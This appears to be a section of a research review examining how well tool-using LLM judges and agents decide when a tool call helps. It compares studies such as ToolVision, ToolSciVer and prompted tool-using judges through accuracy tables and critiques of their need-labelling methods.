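A developer could apply interface randomization to a judge with almost no changes to the method. Renaming a tool doesn't affect which answer is better, so the existing training pairs and labels would still work. OpenReward would be a good candidate because it has three search tools. If those tools had random names and reworded descriptions, and the system prompt no longer assigned tools to types of question, OpenReward would have to match the question to a description instead of a familiar name. TIR-Judge has only Python, so randomization could make it robust to a new name but couldn't teach it to choose between tools.

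Using a wider variety of tools would take more work, because each tool needs answers it can help check. DIVE's method of running the tools first might help. A developer could collect real results, then write one answer that agrees with them and one with an error the tools can expose. Some pairs would also need to be easy to judge without a tool, or the judge would learn that every answer requires a call.

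A judge often has a suitable tool and still has to decide whether an answer needs checking. The benchmarks in these studies rarely test that decision. They mostly present a task that requires a tool, or a request that none of the tools fits. The route checks in *AdaReasoner* come closest to a judge's work, since the model receives a proposed answer and decides whether it is right. The new route planner made the model less accurate on these checks.

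## Measurements of whether calls fall where checking helps

An average call rate doesn't show which items received the calls. Wu and colleagues had seven task-solving models describe the same entities with web search forbidden, required and optional. They also calculated the best possible score by taking, for each item, the better of its scores without search and with required search. The table shows results for three of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

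| Model | No search | Search required | Free choice | Items searched by choice | Best possible | Items searched at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 | 39% |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.5 searched about equally often. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72, compared with the roughly 0.66 it would have scored with randomly placed searches, so it mostly searched where searching helped more than average. GPT-5.5 did no better than random placement. Qwen3-30B-A3B searched on close to the ideal number of items but still scored 0.08 below the best possible score, so many of its searches were on the wrong items. The best possible score is slightly too high because it also counts chance differences between two runs.

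Accuracy can also hide badly placed calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained task-solving agents with web search and Python on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one run, they put the meaningless tag "[WEB_INDEX_742]" before every factual question. They then tested the agent on maths problems from GSM8K, which it had not trained on. It searched the web on 0.9% of the problems without the tag and 40.1% with it, while its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent had learned to search when it saw the tag, much like the invented rule "numbers, so calculator", and it carried that rule over to new problems.

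The shortcut formed only for web search, which the agent had learned to use well. Tags linked to Python had little effect, and the agent had made little progress on the maths problems. The researchers removed the shortcut by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, rated unnecessary. Such calls are easy to rate when an agent searches the web for help with arithmetic. A judge's search would be harder to rate, because whether it is needed depends on whether a plausible answer contains an error.

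Rating the calls a model makes also leaves out the calls it should have made. *PRIOR* had GPT-6.1-Sol rate whether a model's first call was justified, but only in attempts that contained a call. Missed calls are a risk when developers try to reduce tool use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested prompts that discourage needless calls and found that these prompts also suppress necessary ones.

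Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model, so a fixed list of such questions won't suit every model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) has each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counts a question as needing a tool if any attempt fails. The same question often counts as needing a tool for one model but not for another. This criterion is strict, since a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

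### How ToolVision measures need

*ToolVision* bases its bonus for tool use on how often its task-solving model is correct with and without tools. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answers each image question 16 times with tools disabled. If at most eight answers are correct, it makes eight more attempts with tools optional. *ToolVision* then counts how many of those eight attempts are correct with a tool call and how many are correct without one.

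| Label | Correct without tools, of 16 | Result with tools available, of 8 | Training questions | Bonus for successful tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong need | 0–8 | At least 2 correct with a call, at most 1 correct without | 8,460 | 0.5 |
| Weak need | 0–8 | Exactly 1 correct with a call | 6,481 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 9–15 | No attempts made | 9,980 | 0 |

The training set leaves out questions that the model always answers correctly without tools and hard questions on which tools show no clear benefit. The measurement started from 118,724 questions and took 716 GPU-hours, about 40% as many as the reinforcement learning.

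These labels are only a rough guide to whether a tool helps. Suppose a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and calling a tool makes no difference. If it calls the tool on all eight attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least two are correct, which earns the label "strong need". Subtracting the success rate without tools from the success rate with them would remove this bias. The "ordinary" label can miss questions where a tool would help. A model that gets a question right nine times out of 16 could gain a lot from a tool, but questions with this label were never tried with tools.

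The labels still made a large difference to accuracy. As a control, the researchers gave the same 0.2 bonus on every question. The table shows results on five benchmarks not among the training sources.

| Benchmark | Base model | After supervised stage | Same bonus everywhere | Bonus by need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V* | 77.5% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 72.4% | 74.3% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
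| HR-Bench 8K | 68.1% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 75.9% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| MME-RealWorld-CN | 57.4% | 54.4% | 50.6% | 68.7% |

The need-based bonus averaged about 0.22 across the training questions, so its size can't explain the advantage. The researchers trained each version only once, but the gaps of 5 to 18 points are large and consistent. The benchmarks are new datasets, though some of the task types also appeared in training. For example, 4,096 of the training questions were on visual search, the skill that V* tests.

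There is less evidence on whether the calls fell where checking helps. *ToolVision* reports how often the trained model used the most relevant tool on three benchmarks: an object finder on 72% of V* questions, a text reader on 84% of OCRBench questions, and an object counter on every question in a counting test. It doesn't compare those calls with the questions the model could answer without tools, and it gives no scores for the trained model with tools disabled.

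The published figures allow a rough check for OCRBench, which tests reading text in images and on which the base model scored 81.9%. Even if all the base model's errors fell on questions where the trained model later called the text reader, the base model would have averaged about 78% on those questions. Most of these calls therefore went to questions the base model could usually answer. The trained model may have learned the sensible but coarse rule of calling the text reader whenever a question involves text.

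### Checking scientific claims

*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide whether the tables, charts and figures in a scientific paper support a claim. The models can read one row or column of a table, convert a chart to text, or zoom in on part of a figure. Verifying a claim is closer to a judge's work than answering a question is, but these models don't compare answers from other models as ordinary judges do.

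The reward multiplies the credit for a correct, well-formatted answer by an efficiency factor, which depends on the other attempts at the same claim. If any attempt was correct without a tool, the factor is 1 for no calls, 0.90 for one call and 0.77 for two. If every correct attempt used a tool, an attempt with no calls gets a factor of 0, and the correct attempts with the fewest calls get 1.

In the first case, a call is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by about 11% in relative terms, for example from 80% to 89%. This is close to the ideal rule with a penalty for each call, unlike OpenReward's bonus for searching.

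The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on two benchmarks. SciVer groups its claims by the kind of reasoning they require, and MuSciClaims by scientific field.

| Type of claim | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, with tools | Trained, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciVer, analytic | 71.9% | 70.3% | 85.2% |
| SciVer, direct | 74.2% | 75.4% | 80.6% |
| SciVer, parallel | 68.6% | 65.3% | 77.1% |
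| SciVer, sequential | 65.7% | 69.3% | 81.7% |
| MuSciClaims, biology | 60.5% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| MuSciClaims, physics | 51.0% | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| MuSciClaims, chemistry | 71.8% | 69.9% | 79.6% |

Accuracy rose on every type of claim, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the model called tools on each type. Across both benchmarks, it made 0.74 calls per claim under a prompt that encouraged tool use. A version trained without the efficiency factor made 1.05 calls, was 4 to 5 points less accurate, and wrote responses that were twice as long on average. The model trained with the factor may have made fewer calls and been more accurate because it was more selective, but shorter and clearer reasoning could also explain both results.

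Training improved the choice of tool. It raised the share of calls that went to the table tools from 78% to 89% on claims about tables, and the share that went to the chart tool from 68% to 74% on claims about charts. On figures with several panels, however, only 51% of the trained model's calls ran successfully. Its accuracy there was still 7 points higher than that of the untrained model without tools, so the calls may not have been the main cause of the gain.

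Another experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from better reasoning. Zhou and colleagues removed the images and tools from 300 examples and gave each model a written statement of the relevant evidence. The trained model answered 71.7% correctly and the untrained model 60.3%. This 11.3-point gap is about as large as the whole gain on SciVer, from 70.1% to 81.2%. The two sets of questions differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, and Zhou and colleagues do not report a run of the trained model with the images but without the tools.

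Zhou and colleagues tested the model outside the training task on three sets of ordinary questions about charts and figures. Its average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. The prompts contained no instructions for using tools, so this result measures chart reading and does not show when the model would call a tool in a new domain.

The paper lists the same number of SciVer claims in each category for training and testing, with a total of 2,000 in each set. If these were the same claims, the test would measure memory. But the published percentages fit a test of 1,000 claims, split 256, 248, 245 and 251, so the paper may have repeated the training counts as test counts by mistake.

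### Searching only for what the model doesn't know

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, repeat the paired measurement throughout training, so that it keeps up with what the model has learned. Their task-solving models answer factual questions with a Wikipedia search. For each training question, the current model makes 16 attempts with search and eight without. The researchers then pick one correct attempt for the model to imitate, alongside the usual reinforcement learning:

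- If only attempts with search succeed, the model imitates the correct one with the fewest searches.
- If both kinds succeed, it imitates a correct attempt without search.
- If only attempts without search succeed, it also imitates one of those.
- If all attempts fail, it has nothing to imitate.

Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven question sets was 1.85 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. More than a third of that gain comes from Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, of which the model got six more right. On questions that require several linked facts, searches fell from 3.16 to 2.60 per question.

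A cruder method, OTC, rewards the model for making fewer calls. It cut searches further, to 2.06, but lowered accuracy on those questions from 45.4% to 41.3%. Zhou and colleagues adapted their efficiency factor from OTC and saw accuracy rise, so rewarding fewer calls can raise or lower accuracy depending on the task and the details of the method.

There is less evidence that the model searches selectively on simple questions that typically need one lookup. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.00 searches on them after this training, compared with 1.05 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that skipped the search whenever it knew the answer should average well below one, unless it often searched twice on the other questions. Qwen2.5-7B more likely searched once on almost every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

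Chen, Zong and colleagues provide no evidence on whether the model's ability to recognise its limits transfers to a domain it wasn't trained on. All seven test sets contain factual questions, and the model uses the same Wikipedia search for all of them. Learning when to look up a date may not help a model decide when to check a calculation. The paper also doesn't compare the questions on which the model searched at test time with those on which searching helped.

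The method would need changes before it could train a judge. It counts a question as known if at least one of the eight attempts without search is correct. A judge that guesses between two answers eight times will be correct at least once 99.6% of the time, so training would teach it to skip nearly every check.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The model was asked whether the film director Maurice Pialat or Arline Burks Gant died first. With search, it found that Pialat died in 2003, but for Gant it found only a page about a different person named Burks, who died in 1943. It decided this Burks might be Gant and answered incorrectly. Without search, it said it believed Gant had lived until 2011 and correctly chose Pialat. The researchers treat the correct answer as knowledge that the search overrode, but with only two possible answers, it could easily have been a lucky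 guess.

ToolVision's cut-off would have a milder version of the same problem. A judge that guessed between two answers would be right at least nine times out of 16 on about 40% of items. Those items would count as ordinary and earn no bonus for a useful call.

### What prompting achieves without judge training

The prompted judges of Findeis and colleagues are a useful baseline, because trained judges should at least do better than prompted ones. Before each verdict, a language model answers fixed questions about the text, such as whether it contains maths that may benefit from careful checking. The system uses the answers to decide which of three tools to run: a web fact-checker, a code checker or a maths checker. If none seems useful, it returns the verdict of an ordinary judge without tools.

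In the domains the tools were built for, the results were good but uneven. On difficult programming problems, adding tools raised a GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%. All the judges without tools scored below chance on these problems, apparently because they preferred the style of GPT-4's faulty programs to that of the correct solutions. On one set of maths solutions, tools raised the same judge's accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%. On another set, made up of problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge without tools did better than every version with them.

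The system usually avoided tools where they were unlikely to help. It fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of items about chat and safety, compared with 0.2% to 2.2% in the target domains. Its overall accuracy on the chat and safety items fell by at most about 2 points. Since the fallback can't change a verdict, the whole loss came from the roughly 26% of items on which the system ran a tool. A 2-point overall loss means that accuracy on those items fell by nearly 8 points.

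Findeis and colleagues examined 30 items where the system had used tools and reached the wrong verdict. In nine, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, when a user made a harmful request, it sometimes fact-checked both replies and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the refusal. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

A difference in call rates between domains can also hide poor decisions within them. On simple programming tasks, judges based on GPT-4 models were already right more than 97% of the time, and adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The system recognised that the answers contained code, but none of its questions covered whether the judge could already tell which program was correct without tools.

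The set questions seem to have been essential. Simply giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search didn't noticeably improve its judgments on any of four datasets. With the longer prompt, it also often failed to give a verdict in the required format. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, and current models may need less guidance.

### No such measurement for a trained judge

No published study appears to have measured whether a trained judge's calls fall where checking helps in a new domain. Xu and colleagues note that most earlier work on judges with tools relied on prompts instead of training the judge to decide when to call, so that work could not have measured this. The studies of trained judges report accuracy or, in ARM-Thinker's case, average call rates. The photograph verifier LocalAgent comes closest, but its call rates reflect only the need for a call.

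Findeis and colleagues ran one trained reward model, Themis, on their own data. It agreed with the correct verdict 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, on sets covering long factual answers, maths, code, and chat and safety. The test was not entirely fair to Themis, so these scores may overstate how badly it transfers to new domains. Its code tool requires test cases for each program, which these datasets don't include, so the tool could not return useful results. The researchers also say that errors in their own setup may have contributed, and they don't report which tools Themis called or on which items.
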